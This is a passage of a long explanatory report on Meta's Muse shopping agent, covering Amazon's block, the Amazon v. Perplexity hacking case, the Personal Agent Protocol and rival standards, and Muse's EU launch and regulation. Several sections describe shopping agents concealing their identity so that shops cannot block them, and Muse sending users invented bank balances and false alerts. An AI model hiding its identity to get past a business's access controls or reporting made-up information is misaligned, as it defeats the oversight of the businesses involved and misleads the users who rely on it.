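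Meta did not respond to Bloomberg, Business Insider or GeekWire about the block, so its answers to the other two complaints are unknown. The more serious of the two is that Muse doesn't identify itself, because Amazon then has to tell a customer's Muse from a thief's program using the same uncertain clues it uses for any other visitor.

Amazon later added that Muse scrapes account data and bypasses the personalised parts of Amazon's pages, so that customers see products that don't fit their shopping history. This objection is weak, because customers who send an agent have presumably decided to do without recommendations based on past orders, and they can open Amazon if they want them.

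TechSpot reports that Amazon is also working to block agents from Google and OpenAI, so switching to a rival agent is unlikely to help someone who wants to shop on Amazon.

Meta and Amazon have been negotiating since September. Herrera reported on 25 November, citing people familiar with the matter, that the companies had met several times to discuss a deal that would connect Muse to Amazon's store. Two of the main issues are how Muse would present Amazon's search results and what would happen to advertising. Both chief executives would probably have to approve an agreement, and it was unclear whether the companies would reach one, so it is safer to plan Christmas shopping as if the block will stay.

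The subjects of these talks suggest that the September complaints were about more than security. Amazon earned $68.6 billion from advertising, nearly a tenth of its yearly revenue, and much of that depends on people looking at its pages. An agent that goes straight to the best grinder skips the sponsored ones above it. If security were Amazon's only concern, the companies could mostly solve it with a proper login system and a way for Muse to identify itself. The security complaints may still be justified, but the dispute over money seems harder to resolve.

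Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors in October that few customers buy through outside agents because the experience is "still not great". The three failed purchases in PYMNTS's test support him. But his argument is slightly odd, since Amazon blocks those agents and the block is one reason the experience is poor. In November Jassy said that Amazon hadn't ruled out admitting outside agents if they offered a "fair exchange of value".

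### Amazon v. Perplexity

In November 2025, before Muse existed, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over the Assistant, a shopping agent in Perplexity's web browser, Comet. The case is the closest there is to a legal test of what Muse does, but it concerns a different design and leaves most of the questions about Muse open.

In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Judge Smith (2026) describes how the Assistant works. Comet runs on the user's own computer. When the user asks for an item from Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on what to click. Amazon told Perplexity both before and after the release that Perplexity's agent wasn't welcome. Identifying the agent in the user-agent string would have allowed Amazon to block it, and Perplexity chose not to do so.

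Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. Under the federal law, Amazon had to show, among other things, that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information and caused a loss of at least $5,000 within a year.

On 9 March 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco granted a preliminary injunction barring Perplexity's agents from the protected areas of Amazon's store while the case continued (Law360, *Judge Enjoins Perplexity AI From Accessing Protected Areas Of Amazon.com*, 2026). The judge reasoned that the Assistant had the customer's permission to enter a password-protected account but not Amazon's. She had earlier called it a close decision. Perplexity appealed, and the appeals court suspended the order during the appeal.

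On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, cancelled the injunction. The decision depended on who "accesses" Amazon when a user shops with the Assistant. The law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company, and the judges considered the Assistant a tool. They concluded that the user accesses Amazon with the Assistant's help, because the user's browser, not Perplexity's servers, exchanges data with Amazon's servers. On this technical point they quoted a brief supporting Perplexity from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), Mozilla and others.

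Amazon and Perplexity each relied on an older case, and the judges found that neither fitted. Amazon cited a 2016 decision against Power Ventures, a company that kept causing messages to be sent on Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop. But the court in that case had assumed, without discussion, that the company accessed Facebook's computers. Perplexity cited a case about a browser extension that passively recorded what Facebook had already sent to its users, but the Assistant does more than record.

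The judges had no close precedent, so they applied the rule that courts resolve real ambiguity in criminal laws in favour of the accused. They were also concerned that if Perplexity was breaking into Amazon's computers, ordinary customers who asked it to shop for them might be guilty of helping, and they thought it unlikely that Congress had wanted that.

Amazon's evidence of harm didn't persuade the judges either. Amazon argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method, which could damage customers' opinion of Amazon. The judges found this harm rather abstract. They also thought it unclear how much customers would blame the Assistant for a worse experience, since the customers had chosen to use it.

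The decision doesn't oblige Amazon to admit any agent. Smith wrote in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access to its store through its terms of service, and the pop-up for Muse users relies on those terms. *Who's Really at the Keyboard?* (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's advice to retailers, called the decision an early and influential guide to their legal options, and contract law is now the obvious one.

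The judges also left open whether Perplexity might be liable under other laws, and whether a company could control its agent so closely that the company itself would be accessing the shop. The case isn't over, because the appeals court ruled only on the temporary order. On 21 September, the day after the block on Muse began, Amazon filed an amended complaint. Constantin reports that it accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with how its own servers worked. The court's August reasoning depended heavily on what those servers do, so new facts about them could matter a great deal.

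The most important open question for Muse is whether it matters where the browser runs. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), another law firm's analysis, stresses that in Perplexity's case the user's own browser sent the requests to Amazon. Muse's browser runs on Meta's computers, as Axios reported at the launch. Amazon could therefore argue that Meta accesses its site in a way that Perplexity never did. Meta could reply that each virtual machine works only for one person, on that person's instructions, and is therefore the user's tool wherever it runs. Meta's argument seems reasonable, but the August decision is limited to Comet's facts and doesn't settle the question.

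### Who decides how a customer shops

The argument on the customer's side is that people have always been able to send someone else to the shop with a list and some money, and the shop has never had a say in who goes. An outside helper is also more likely than the shop's own to act in the customer's interest. Amazon has had its own AI agents since 2025, and it has little reason to let them point out that a rival sells the same grinder for $15 less. The appeals court gave this view some support when it wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice". The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents* notes that the institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the law.

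Unlike a friend who shops for someone, Meta keeps copies of passwords for millions of customers and competes with the shop for advertisers. A single fault in Muse's software could also place thousands of wrong orders in a day, and the shop would have to deal with the returns.

Amazon spokesperson Lara Hendrickson told Bloomberg that apps that buy from other businesses on a customer's behalf should operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part, as delivery apps do with restaurants and online travel agencies do with airlines. Restaurants have good reasons to want this, because they get the complaints when a driver they didn't hire delivers cold food. But a delivery app finds customers for the restaurant and acts as an intermediary. A Muse user who asks for something from Amazon is already Amazon's customer, with an account and a saved address, and has chosen the shop without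 Meta's help.

That is less true of someone who asks only for a coffee grinder and lets Muse pick the shop, and such requests are a greater threat to Amazon. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon’s fight with Meta*, asks who owns the customer relationship when an agent does the buying. When people shop on Amazon's own pages, the company learns what they looked at and rejected, and it can suggest filters to go with the grinder. When Muse does the shopping, Meta learns what they considered, while Amazon receives only the order. Muse may place the next order with another shop, and if Meta earns a commission on purchases, it will have a financial interest in which shop Muse chooses.

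Amazon suffers a real loss when customers skip its sponsored results, but it isn't obvious that customers should prevent it, because shops have no right to their attention. Amazon has a much better case on passwords and identification, because a shop that must protect accounts from thieves can fairly insist on knowing whether a program is logging in and whose it is.

An agent that identifies itself is easy to block. Perplexity had reason to expect that Amazon would block its agent if it used an honest user-agent string, and Amazon would probably have done the same to Muse. As long as shops can refuse any agent for any reason, agent makers have an incentive to hide their agents' identity, and shops have an incentive to treat anonymous programs as hostile. A deal between Amazon and Meta would solve this for Muse on Amazon, but it would do little for a smaller company that Amazon has no reason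 to negotiate with.

Some websites, including the local business review site Yelp, require agents to pay for access instead of blocking them. This is better for Meta than a ban, because it can decide whether the reviews are worth the price. Users have no say in that decision and may not notice its effects. If Muse can't read Yelp, it still answers a request for a good plumber with a tidy list of names, so it is worth asking which review sites the list is based on.

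## The proposed standard for agents to identify themselves to businesses

On 6 October 2026, the day before the iPad app came out, Meta and Sierra announced the Personal Agent Protocol, or Poppy, a standard for how personal agents identify themselves to businesses and get permission to act there. Sierra sells AI customer service agents to companies. Its co-founder Bret Taylor leads the effort and also chairs OpenAI, according to BriefTea's *Meta and Walmart Write the Rulebook for Shopping AI Agents*, a summary of a CNBC report.

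Sierra's announcement, "Introducing Personal Agent Protocol", named six partners: Genesys, Instinct, Rocket, Shopify, Stripe and Walmart. Amazon had been blocking Muse for two weeks by then. *Meta discusses protocols for agentic commerce* (Hutchinson, 2026) described Meta as trying to ease online shops' concerns about how Muse reaches their websites.

According to Sierra's page about its co-founder Bret Taylor, the first public draft of the standard appeared on 9 October and version 1.0 on 13 November. The draft came out under the Apache License 2.0, which lets anyone use and change it for free.

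According to the Personal Agent Protocol website, a company currently either blocks an agent or lets it log in as the customer, with all the customer's rights. The standard adds levels of access between these two. A hotel, for example, could let any agent search for rooms, show reservations only after the guest signs in, and require the guest's approval for a booking.

### One visit to a shop

Suppose Muse orders a coffee grinder from a shop that supports the protocol. The grinder is too loud, so the user types on the iPad, "Exchange it for the quieter model."

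Muse first looks for a file called poppy.json, which every participating company publishes in the same place on its website. The file gives the company's name, the permissions an agent can request and the ways it can work with the company. Muse no longer has to search the site for a returns page and guess which button to press.

Next, Muse opens a session as a guest and identifies itself with a digital signature. Charles (2026) explains the method in *Personal Agent Protocol 0.11*, an account of software he wrote for the first draft. The agent signs with a secret key, and the shop checks the signature against a public key that the agent's maker has published. But the signature doesn't prove that the agent behaves well. A fraudster can also create keys for a new agent, so the shop still has to decide which agents to trust.

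The shop also receives an identifier for the user, which is different at every company, so two shops can't compare identifiers to find shared customers. They could still match customers by an email or delivery address that the user has given to both.

As a guest, Muse can ask, without anyone logging in, whether the shop takes back a grinder that someone has used. *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents* (Dina, 2026) gives checking stock as another example of what a guest can do.

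The shop needs the order to make the exchange, so it now asks the user to sign in. This step uses OAuth, as many of Muse's connectors do. The user logs in on the shop's page and chooses what Muse may do. The shop then gives Muse a token to send with each later request, and checks each request against the user's choice. In Charles's software, the agent must also prove with every request that it holds the right key, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it.

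A company can also let the agent sign in for the user with an email address and password. This is quicker, but someone other than the shop then handles the password, which is one of Amazon's objections. Signing in on the shop's own page is better when users have the choice.

In the first draft, the user could choose only between read access and write access. Version 1.0 lets companies define narrower permissions and describe them in plain words. *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (Park, 2026), an account on the website of South Korea's PyTorch developer community, reproduces an example from the specification with separate permissions for seeing orders, changing orders and using saved addresses. A note in the example says an agent doesn't need the address permission to enter an address at checkout. The grinder's owner can grant both order permissions and refuse the one for saved addresses. Someone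 who only wants Muse to track a parcel needs to grant only the permission to see orders.

Finally, the shop proposes the exchange. Charles describes an extension in which the shop sends a numbered version of the proposed change and the user approves exactly that version. If the user approves an even exchange and the shop then finds that the quieter grinder costs $15 more, the approval doesn't cover the new price.

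Park reports that signed approvals were still a planned feature in November. Without them, a shop probably has to rely on the agent's claim that the user agreed, so Muse's own approval requests still matter even at a shop that follows the standard.

The whole visit counts as one session, so if the exchange goes wrong and the user phones the shop, an employee could in principle see both the question Muse asked as a guest and the change it made after the login.

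### Web pages, APIs and company agents

A company can let agents reach it through its web pages, its APIs or its own AI agent. It can start with one and add the others later.

Web pages are the most familiar option because Muse already uses them. Under the standard, Muse's browser also proves which session it belongs to, and the shop applies the user's permissions on every page. An agent with read access could open the order but not cancel it, whereas an ordinary login would let it do both. This only works if the shop has programmed its pages to enforce the limits, which could be a lot of work for an old website with hundreds of pages.

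With an API, as with a connector, Muse doesn't have to read the order off a page. The standard doesn't replace a company's API, but gives the agent its location and a record of what the user has allowed there.

On the third route, Muse writes to the company's agent as a customer would write to a help desk. The user can also join the conversation, and each side states whether a person or an AI is speaking. This route is useful for requests that don't fit a form, such as a return one day after the deadline. But the company's agent works for the company and may offer store credit even when a refund is available, and Muse may accept if the user hasn't ruled that out. Users can guard against this by listing the acceptable outcomes in the request, for example "exchange or full refund, no credit".

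Sierra sells this kind of company agent, so it has a commercial interest in the third route. That doesn't make the standard worse, and companies can use another supplier or none.

### Who has joined and what works

By mid-November the standard had more than 100 design partners, companies that help to develop or test it. Park reports that the logos shown with the version 1.0 announcement included OpenAI's and Visa's. OpenAI had joined recently, since BriefTea wrote on 6 October that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had joined. There was still no confirmation that Anthropic, Google or Amazon had. Programmers can use a ready-made set of instructions for Anthropic's Claude Code to add the protocol to their company's website, but that doesn't make Anthropic a partner.

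A logo is also a weak commitment, and OpenAI's doesn't mean that ChatGPT looks for the file when it visits a shop. According to Park's summary of Sierra's announcement, however, the protocol is on for every Muse user, and Muse checks for the file on every site it visits.

On the business side, the largest step came from Shopify, which publishes the file automatically for every shop that uses its software. Three other companies appeared in the announcement as users of the standard, but they had got very different distances:

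- **Mercury**, which offers banking services, lets customers' agents check balances, sort expenses and request transfers. It sends a transfer only after the request has gone through the account's approval rules.
- **Turkish Airlines** lets agents look up fares and flight status, and find a booking from its reservation code and the passenger's surname. Buying a ticket without leaving the conversation was still in development.
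- **Synchrony**, a lender that finances purchases in shops, was only exploring how agents could help people find products they can afford.

In the Turkish Airlines example, the reservation code and surname are both in the confirmation email, so an agent that can read the inbox can find the booking without the passenger signing in. Airlines have long let human customers look up bookings with these details, but the new permissions therefore don't cover every way an agent can get a person's data.

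On 17 November Park checked the files of three Shopify shops and Mercury, and all four still used version 0.4, which the specification says is incompatible with 1.0. An agent built only for 1.0 can't use those files. Three shops are a small sample, but Shopify generates the files automatically, so many other shops were probably still using 0.4 too. Muse may be able to read both versions.

Anyone can check whether a shop takes part by typing its web address followed by /.well-known/poppy.json into the iPad's browser. If it does, the browser should show a short text with the version number near the top. An error page means that Muse will have to use the site without the standard.

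### Three other standards

The Personal Agent Protocol is one of several standards for agents that deal with businesses. The three best-known alternatives come from Visa, Google and OpenAI, each working with partners. *Poppy vs MCP, A2A, UCP, ACP, TAP* (2026), a comparison by the independent website poppy.md, predicts that some of these standards will merge or fall out of use.

| Standard | Started by | What it mainly covers | Its part in buying a grinder |
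|---|---|---|---|
| Personal Agent Protocol | Meta and Sierra | What an agent may do in a customer's account | Finding the order later and exchanging it |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa | Telling approved agents from malicious bots | Showing the shop at checkout that the agent is genuine |
| Universal Commerce Protocol | Google and Shopify | Shopping, from the catalogue to the payment | Checking the price, filling the basket and applying a member's discount |
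| Agentic Commerce Protocol | OpenAI and Stripe | At first purchases inside ChatGPT, now mainly finding products | Showing the grinder in ChatGPT, with the payment at the shop |

Visa's standard overlaps with Meta's on identification. According to TechRound, it lets an approved agent send a shop the customer's payment details and information that identifies a returning customer. Dina reports that Microsoft, Stripe, Shopify and the payment company Worldpay have joined. Dina also reports that Visa has connected its system to ChatGPT so that agents can buy from about 175 million merchants. The Personal Agent Protocol left payments for a later extension, so a shop could sensibly use Visa's standard for the checkout and Meta's for the account.

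Google's standard is the closest competitor, and Shopify (2026) announced it in January as a joint project between the two companies. Shopify's *Universal Commerce Protocol* lists Etsy, Target and Wayfair among the backers and explains that shops and agents each declare what they support, including subscriptions and delivery options. Like Poppy, the standard begins with a file at a fixed place on the shop's website. The research firm Forrester notes that in March Google added a way to link a customer's account so that membership benefits carry over.

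poppy.md argues that only Poppy deals with whether the customer has allowed an agent to act on an account, and how far. That is a little too neat, because Google's account linking already covers part of it, and the AI company Decagon launched a standard called PACT for the same purpose on the same day as Poppy. Poppy is broader than Google's standard in one respect, though. It also suits businesses that aren't shops, such as banks, airlines and internet providers.

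OpenAI's standard has become narrower. OpenAI and Stripe introduced it in 2025 so people could complete purchases inside ChatGPT. AAIF, a foundation that supports open standards for agents, reports that OpenAI shifted its focus to product discovery in March 2026 and left more of the sale to merchants. Everything-PR reports that purchases that start in ChatGPT now finish at the merchant's own checkout or in a retailer's app.

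Retailers had reasons to welcome the change. Forrester describes Walmart's results with the ChatGPT checkout as disappointing. Gap's chief technology officer told CNBC that Google's standard gave merchants more control over the shopping experience than OpenAI's. The Personal Agent Protocol seems designed with this in mind, since it lets each company decide what agents may do and by which route.

Many companies support several of these standards. Stripe has a part in all four, and Shopify works on Google's and Meta's and has joined Visa's. A payment company has reason to support them all, because it wants to process the sale whichever standard wins. A long list of partners is therefore weak evidence of which standard shops will maintain. PYMNTS's *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (2026) reported on 22 November that rival AI companies were working together on protocols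 to help agents communicate, so the number of standards may still grow before it shrinks.

### Whether the standard would end blocking

The standard doesn't require companies to admit any agent. According to the protocol's website, companies decide which personal agents to allow, and their range of choices starts with "Blocked". A shop that recognises Muse by its signature can refuse it and admit a competitor's agent.

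The standard should still reduce accidental blocking, which may have caused some of the trouble Muse users had at Walmart. According to BriefTea, Taylor claims that companies will be able to tell bots from people and see what agents do on their sites.

If Amazon adopted the standard, Muse would identify itself and customers could sign in on Amazon's own page. That would answer two of Amazon's complaints, but customers would still skip its advertising when an agent shops for them. If Amazon didn't offer sessions under the protocol, it still couldn't distinguish Muse from any other unidentified program, because an agent identifies itself when it opens a session. That would change only if Meta decided to have Muse identify itself everywhere.

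Amazon's record with Google's standard for shopping agents is another reason for caution, because a company can help write a standard's rules and still refuse agents. A summary of an article by the financial technology writer Simon Taylor, *AI at the Checkout > AI is the Checkout* (2026), reports that Amazon, Meta and three other companies joined the standard's technical council on 24 April. The report is second-hand, but if it is right, Amazon and Meta were on the council together five months before Amazon blocked Meta's agent.

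Even shops that take part may give agents little access. A shop could let Muse search the catalogue but keep discounts and returns for people who visit in person. The user might see only that Muse couldn't find the discount, without knowing that the shop had blocked it.

Neely (2026), who advises companies on AI, raises a different objection in *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol*, about who controls the standard. Neely expects whoever runs discovery, sets the default permissions and sees the sessions to make the money, even if the standard itself is free. Sierra and Meta were still leading the project in November. The open licence offers some protection, because others can copy the standard and develop it separately, but a copy is of little use if Muse and Shopify don't follow it.

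The default permissions matter most to users. Neely expects most people to accept whatever the sign-in page recommends, and a company or agent maker that prefers broad access can recommend it. The separate identifiers keep shops from comparing customers, but Meta, which runs the agent, would still see its users' visits to every participating business.

Neely also points out that a protocol can determine which agents a business lets in without determining who pays when one makes a mistake. If Muse exchanges the grinder for the wrong model, the session record may show what happened and who approved it. The remedy still depends on the shop's return policy and on Muse's terms, which hold the user responsible for what the agent does.

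## When Muse became available in Europe and why it came later

Meta launched Muse for adults in the European Union on 7 December 2026, 90 days after the American launch. Canada got the agent ten days after the United States, and Britain got it 13 days before the EU.

| Market | Launch in 2026 | Days after the US launch | iPad app |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 8 September | 0 | 7 October |
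| Canada | 18 September | 10 | 7 October |
| United Kingdom | 24 November | 77 | Probably from the launch |
| European Union | 7 December | 90 | Probably from the launch |

Canadians as well as Americans could download the iPad app from its first day, 7 October, as Blake reported at the time. Some reports that month wrongly described it as limited to the United States. Meta didn't yet offer Muse to Europeans on any device.

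### Countries, the iPad and WhatsApp

Meta has not published a list of countries where Muse is available, according to *Meta Muse* (Schock, 2026), a German news item written with AI tools. *Meta's Muse AI Agent Arrives on the App Store in the EU* (Levytam, 2026) reports finding the app in the German, French and Italian stores. A launch in "the EU" should cover all 27 member states, but the local App Store is the better guide. Switzerland and Norway are not in the EU, so the launch may not include them. The App Store depends on the country set in the user's Apple account, so two neighbours in Zurich may see different results.

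The launch reports mention iPhones, Android phones and the web, but not the iPad. The iPhone and iPad versions share one App Store listing, so the iPad version very likely arrived at the same time. An iPad owner can check by searching the App Store for "Muse from Meta", and can use muse.ai in a browser if the app isn't available.

Reports differ on whether Muse works in WhatsApp, mainly because of when they appeared, and the later ones are more reliable. Vegvari called WhatsApp access unconfirmed, but his article came out an hour before Meta's announcement. Hesse (2026) wrote in *Meta Muse*, just after the announcement, that Germans could use the agent in WhatsApp after connecting it once. GeekRadar, citing the announcement, also reported that the same agent is available in WhatsApp, with the same remembered preferences as in the app.

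### Local partners, payment and prices

For Germany, Hesse lists nine partner companies, including the price comparison site idealo, the electronics chain MediaMarktSaturn, the car rental firm SIXT and the classified ads site Kleinanzeigen. *All it takes is a message on WhatsApp* (O'Sullivan, 2026), apparently a translation of an Italian article, lists four for Italy: Eventbrite, the comparison site Facile.it, the classifieds site Subito and the travel company WeRoad. GeekRadar relayed a report that Meta's EU announcement named no European partners. That would be consistent with these lists if the names appear only in the national announcements, and Meta did publish a separate one for Germany.

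Hesse describes the German partners, which are different from connectors, as companies whose websites and offers should work particularly well with Muse. That could mean little more than that they don't block it. He also wonders how much the partnerships will influence what Muse recommends. A user who asks for the cheapest washing machine may therefore want to ask which shops Muse compared, and check the price at one that isn't on the partner list.

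Muse pays through Link, as in the United States, or through PayPal. With PayPal, it can use the account balance or a linked bank account. PayPal's buyer protection applies to eligible purchases on the usual terms. It helps when a parcel never arrives or contains the wrong goods, but usually not when Muse orders the wrong item and the shop delivers it.

For that kind of mistake, EU consumers' legal right to cancel an online purchase matters more than either payment service. They can normally cancel within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, though they may have to pay for the return. If Muse orders a coffee grinder that is too loud, the user can send it back even if it works perfectly. The right doesn't cover some things people are likely to ask an agent to book, including hotel rooms for fixed dates, concert tickets and flights, so an unwanted non-refundable hotel booking is as hard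 to undo in Europe as in America.

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions | $20 or $100 a month | Offered, but Meta's announcement gives no prices |
| Payment | Link | Link or PayPal |
| Insurance for purchases through Link | For some purchases | None for EU residents under Stripe's terms |
| Returning an unwanted online order | Depends mostly on the shop | Usually possible within 14 days by law |
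| Phone calls by Muse | To American businesses, for subscribers | No reported calls to European businesses |
| Use of conversations for training | On until the user switches it off | The same |

Hesse notes that Meta's German announcement gives no usage limits either, so Europeans can't work out in advance how many tasks they get for free. Anyone who wants to subscribe can check the price in the App Store before confirming. European consumer prices include value added tax, while American prices usually leave out sales tax, so a higher figure in euros isn't necessarily a worse deal.

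None of the launch reports gives a separate list of connectors for the EU. Connectors are part of the agent, so most of them should work in Europe too, but anyone who wants Muse for a particular service should check that its connector is available before paying. Spoken conversations in German and Italian are due later, as is support for Meta's AI glasses. Schock adds that Meta hasn't said which languages Muse supports.

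Reports of the EU launch describe two features worth knowing about on any device. With Spaces, Muse builds small tools, such as a family planner or a savings tracker, and keeps them up to date. Users can also make Muse's unprompted suggestions less frequent or turn them off, according to O'Sullivan. That is worth considering because Meta's own employees received invented bank balances.

### The EU data settings

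GeekRadar explains that in the EU too, the setting for model training is separate from account access and approval requests. It is on by default, as Dobler (2026) reports in *Meta Muse startet in der EU, KI-Training ist aktiviert*. To opt out, users open the data controls in Muse's settings and switch off the option called "Help improve our AI models". According to Meta, this choice also covers earlier conversations, but only for future development.

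Meta also promises not to train on interactions that contain private messages, such as emails and Instagram direct messages, but it isn't clear which interactions this covers. If Muse reads an email from a doctor and the user later asks in the chat what to do about the diagnosis, the question may or may not count. A calendar entry or an invoice in accounting software isn't a message, so the promise may not cover it. Users who connect such services therefore have more reason to switch training off than they might expect from the promise.

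### Data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to Muse. Meta needs a legal reason for each use of personal data, must explain those uses, and must give people a copy of their data or delete it on request, with some exceptions. It must also usually report serious data leaks to a regulator within 72 hours. Meta would probably have had to report October's exposure of shared Muse chats if it had involved people in the EU.

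Reading mail raises a harder question because an inbox contains other people's data. A friend who writes about an illness has agreed to tell the user, not Meta. The GDPR exempts people who handle such data for purely personal purposes, so the user is unlikely to break it by connecting an inbox, but Meta, as a company, has no such exemption. Health information has especially strict rules, and lawyers can reasonably disagree about how they apply when an agent comes across it while looking for a train ticket. Email providers have handled strangers' messages for decades, but they mostly store and filter them, while an agent can combine a message with other data and act on it.

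The training setting is on by default, which doesn't count as consent under the GDPR because consent requires an active choice. Meta therefore probably relies on "legitimate interests", a legal ground that lets a company use data without asking first if its reasons outweigh the effect on people's rights. Users must then be able to object, which they can do by turning the setting off. It is up to regulators and courts to decide whether Meta's reasons outweigh that effect for conversations with a personal agent, which can be about debts or a divorce.

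Ireland's Data Protection Commission would normally take the lead, because Meta has its European headquarters in Dublin. Vegvari and Schock report only the European Commission's comments on the launch, so Muse's arrival is not evidence that the Irish regulator has approved it. The GDPR has no general procedure for approving a new service in advance. Regulators mostly examine a service once people are using it, so Muse's European settings could still change.

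### The Digital Markets Act

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) imposes extra duties on a few very large companies, which it calls gatekeepers. Most of these duties apply to services that the European Commission has designated. Meta is a gatekeeper, and its designated services include Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, but not Muse. On 30 November Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, confirmed that Meta had given notice of the launch. Vegvari reports both this confirmation and Muse's status under the DMA. Schock stresses that the Commission had not approved anything.

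Muse could become a designated service later. The DMA covers virtual assistants, which it defines broadly as software that handles a person's requests and gives access to other services, and that fairly describes Muse. But the usual test requires at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU, over three years. A new agent can't meet that soon, although the Commission can also designate a service after an investigation.

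A gatekeeper may not combine personal data from a designated service with data from its other services unless the user consents. This already matters for Muse, which uses Instagram data in another Meta product when it turns a recipe saved on Instagram into a shopping list. A user who deliberately connects Instagram for this purpose has arguably consented, but Meta would find it harder to defend using Instagram data that the user had never connected.

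Meta has already had to change its main business, advertising, over how it gets this consent. The European Commission's *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025) describes Meta's commitment to let Facebook and Instagram users choose between sharing all their data for fully personalised ads and sharing less. The commitment concerned advertising on those networks and creates no direct duty for Muse. In June 2026 an EU court partly sided with Meta against the Commission in a case about the act, according to Euronews' *EU court partially sides with Meta in blow to European Commission* (2026).

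A separate dispute under ordinary competition law affects Muse in WhatsApp. Meta had banned other companies' AI assistants from WhatsApp and later charged them fees. In June 2026 the Commission ordered it to keep WhatsApp open to rivals for free while an investigation continued, according to Digital Journal's *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free* (2026). The order can last up to three years, and MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* adds that the Commission rejected Meta's argument that rivals didn't need WhatsApp. The order predates Muse and doesn't set safety requirements for agents, but it should give Europeans who want an assistant in WhatsApp alternatives to Meta's.

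### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act has no separate category for personal agents, so the duties depend on what the system does. Meta has to document the model behind Muse, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, because the act requires this of companies that supply general-purpose models. In 2025 Meta refused to sign the voluntary code that helps companies show they comply, but the duties still apply to it.

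The act also requires that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. It is obvious to the person who installs Muse, but less so to someone selling a used bicycle on Kleinanzeigen who gets a message haggling over the price. If Muse runs that conversation by itself, there is a good argument that the seller has to be told. The argument is much weaker if the user reads and approves a single draft and sends it under their own name, since people have always had help with their letters. Users can avoid the problem by asking Muse to say that it is an AI when it negotiates with strangers.

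The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" uses, such as selecting job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. Booking a dentist appointment is not one of these uses, but having Muse rank job applications might be, and a business owner should get advice before doing so.

### Why Europe waited

Meta's public statements don't explain much about the delay in Europe. Axios reported in September that Muse would "initially" be available in the United States, which suggested that other countries would follow but set no date for Europe. Hesse's and Vegvari's reports on the EU launch give no reason from Meta for the 90-day delay. Vegvari called the launch noteworthy because of the regulatory scrutiny Meta faces in the region, which is reasonable but isn't evidence that scrutiny caused the delay.

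European law is still an obvious possible cause of the delay, partly because Meta has blamed it before. Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, reached Europe in March 2025, about 18 months after its American launch. In *Europe, Meet Your Newest Assistant* (2025), Meta said this had taken "longer than we would have liked" because of Europe's "complex regulatory system". The Irish regulator had played a part. In June 2024 it asked Meta to delay training its models on Europeans' public posts, and Meta postponed the chatbot as well, arguing that it would be second-rate without local data.

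Threads, Meta's social network for short posts, had a similar wait. It opened in the United States and Britain in July 2023 and in the EU a little over five months later, in December. Meta cited uncertainty about upcoming laws, which most observers took to mean the DMA. Muse reached Europe faster than Threads or Meta AI, and it had its main abilities from the start, whereas Meta AI began there with only chat.

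The British launch date suggests that the DMA and the AI Act were not the main obstacle. Neither law applies in Britain, which kept data protection rules very close to the GDPR when it left the EU. If the two laws had been the main obstacle, Meta could have launched in Britain much earlier than in the EU, as it did with Threads. Instead, British users waited 77 days and EU users only 13 more. Clifton (2026), in *Meta’s AI agent Muse launches in the UK*, described Muse as the first agent from a big technology company in Britain and expected regulators there to watch it closely.

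So the laws specific to the EU probably account for only a small part of the wait, unless Meta delayed the British launch to keep it close to the EU one. Data protection rules, which are similar in both markets, could explain more of it, but so could non-legal causes. Meta had to find local partners and arrange payments, and it had much to fix in the American version that autumn. Canada was an easier second market because it is close to the United States in language and shopping habits.

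### What the wait cost and what it brought

Critics of European regulation see waits like this as a loss for consumers. Delayed features are a common complaint about the DMA, and Euronews' *The EU's DMA* (2026) listed them in its headline alongside fines and "unclear benefits". In Muse's case the loss is real. A shop owner in Lyon got the small-business tools 69 days after Meta announced them, when much of the Christmas trade was already over. But the loss is hard to measure because nobody has good figures for how much time Muse saves.

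The opposite view is that waiting let others find the faults first. The day after the American launch, Sakis (2026) told German readers in *Meta Muse* that for now they could watch how the US experiment turned out. Muse then exposed shared chats and alarmed people with invented messages. By the time the agent reached the EU, Meta had suspended the sharing feature and said it had dealt with the false alerts, and Apple had tightened the Mac's permissions. Security experts were still warning against the assistant on launch day, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Reisen buchen, Mails schreiben* (2026).

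Europeans benefited from these repairs, but so did Americans, and the repairs followed public complaints in North America more than demands from regulators in Brussels or Dublin. A protection found only in the European version would be better evidence that the delay secured stronger controls. Threads had one, since people in the EU could browse it without creating a profile. Reports of the Muse launch describe nothing comparable. The model training setting, where a stricter European default would have been easiest to add, is on by default.

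## Who leads the Muse project and how Meta expects to earn from it

A small group of executives makes Meta's decisions about Muse, from the default settings to the partner shops. Alexandr Wang, Meta's billionaire chief AI officer, is the most responsible for the agent. Globes' *המיליארדר ההיפסטר שמאחורי סוכן ה–AI המצליח של מטא* (2026), a Wall Street Journal profile of Wang that the Israeli newspaper published in Hebrew on 10 October, credits him with taking Muse to the top of the app charts and bringing Meta back into the AI race, but adds that he caused resentment among Meta's employees.

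### Alexandr Wang's career and wealth

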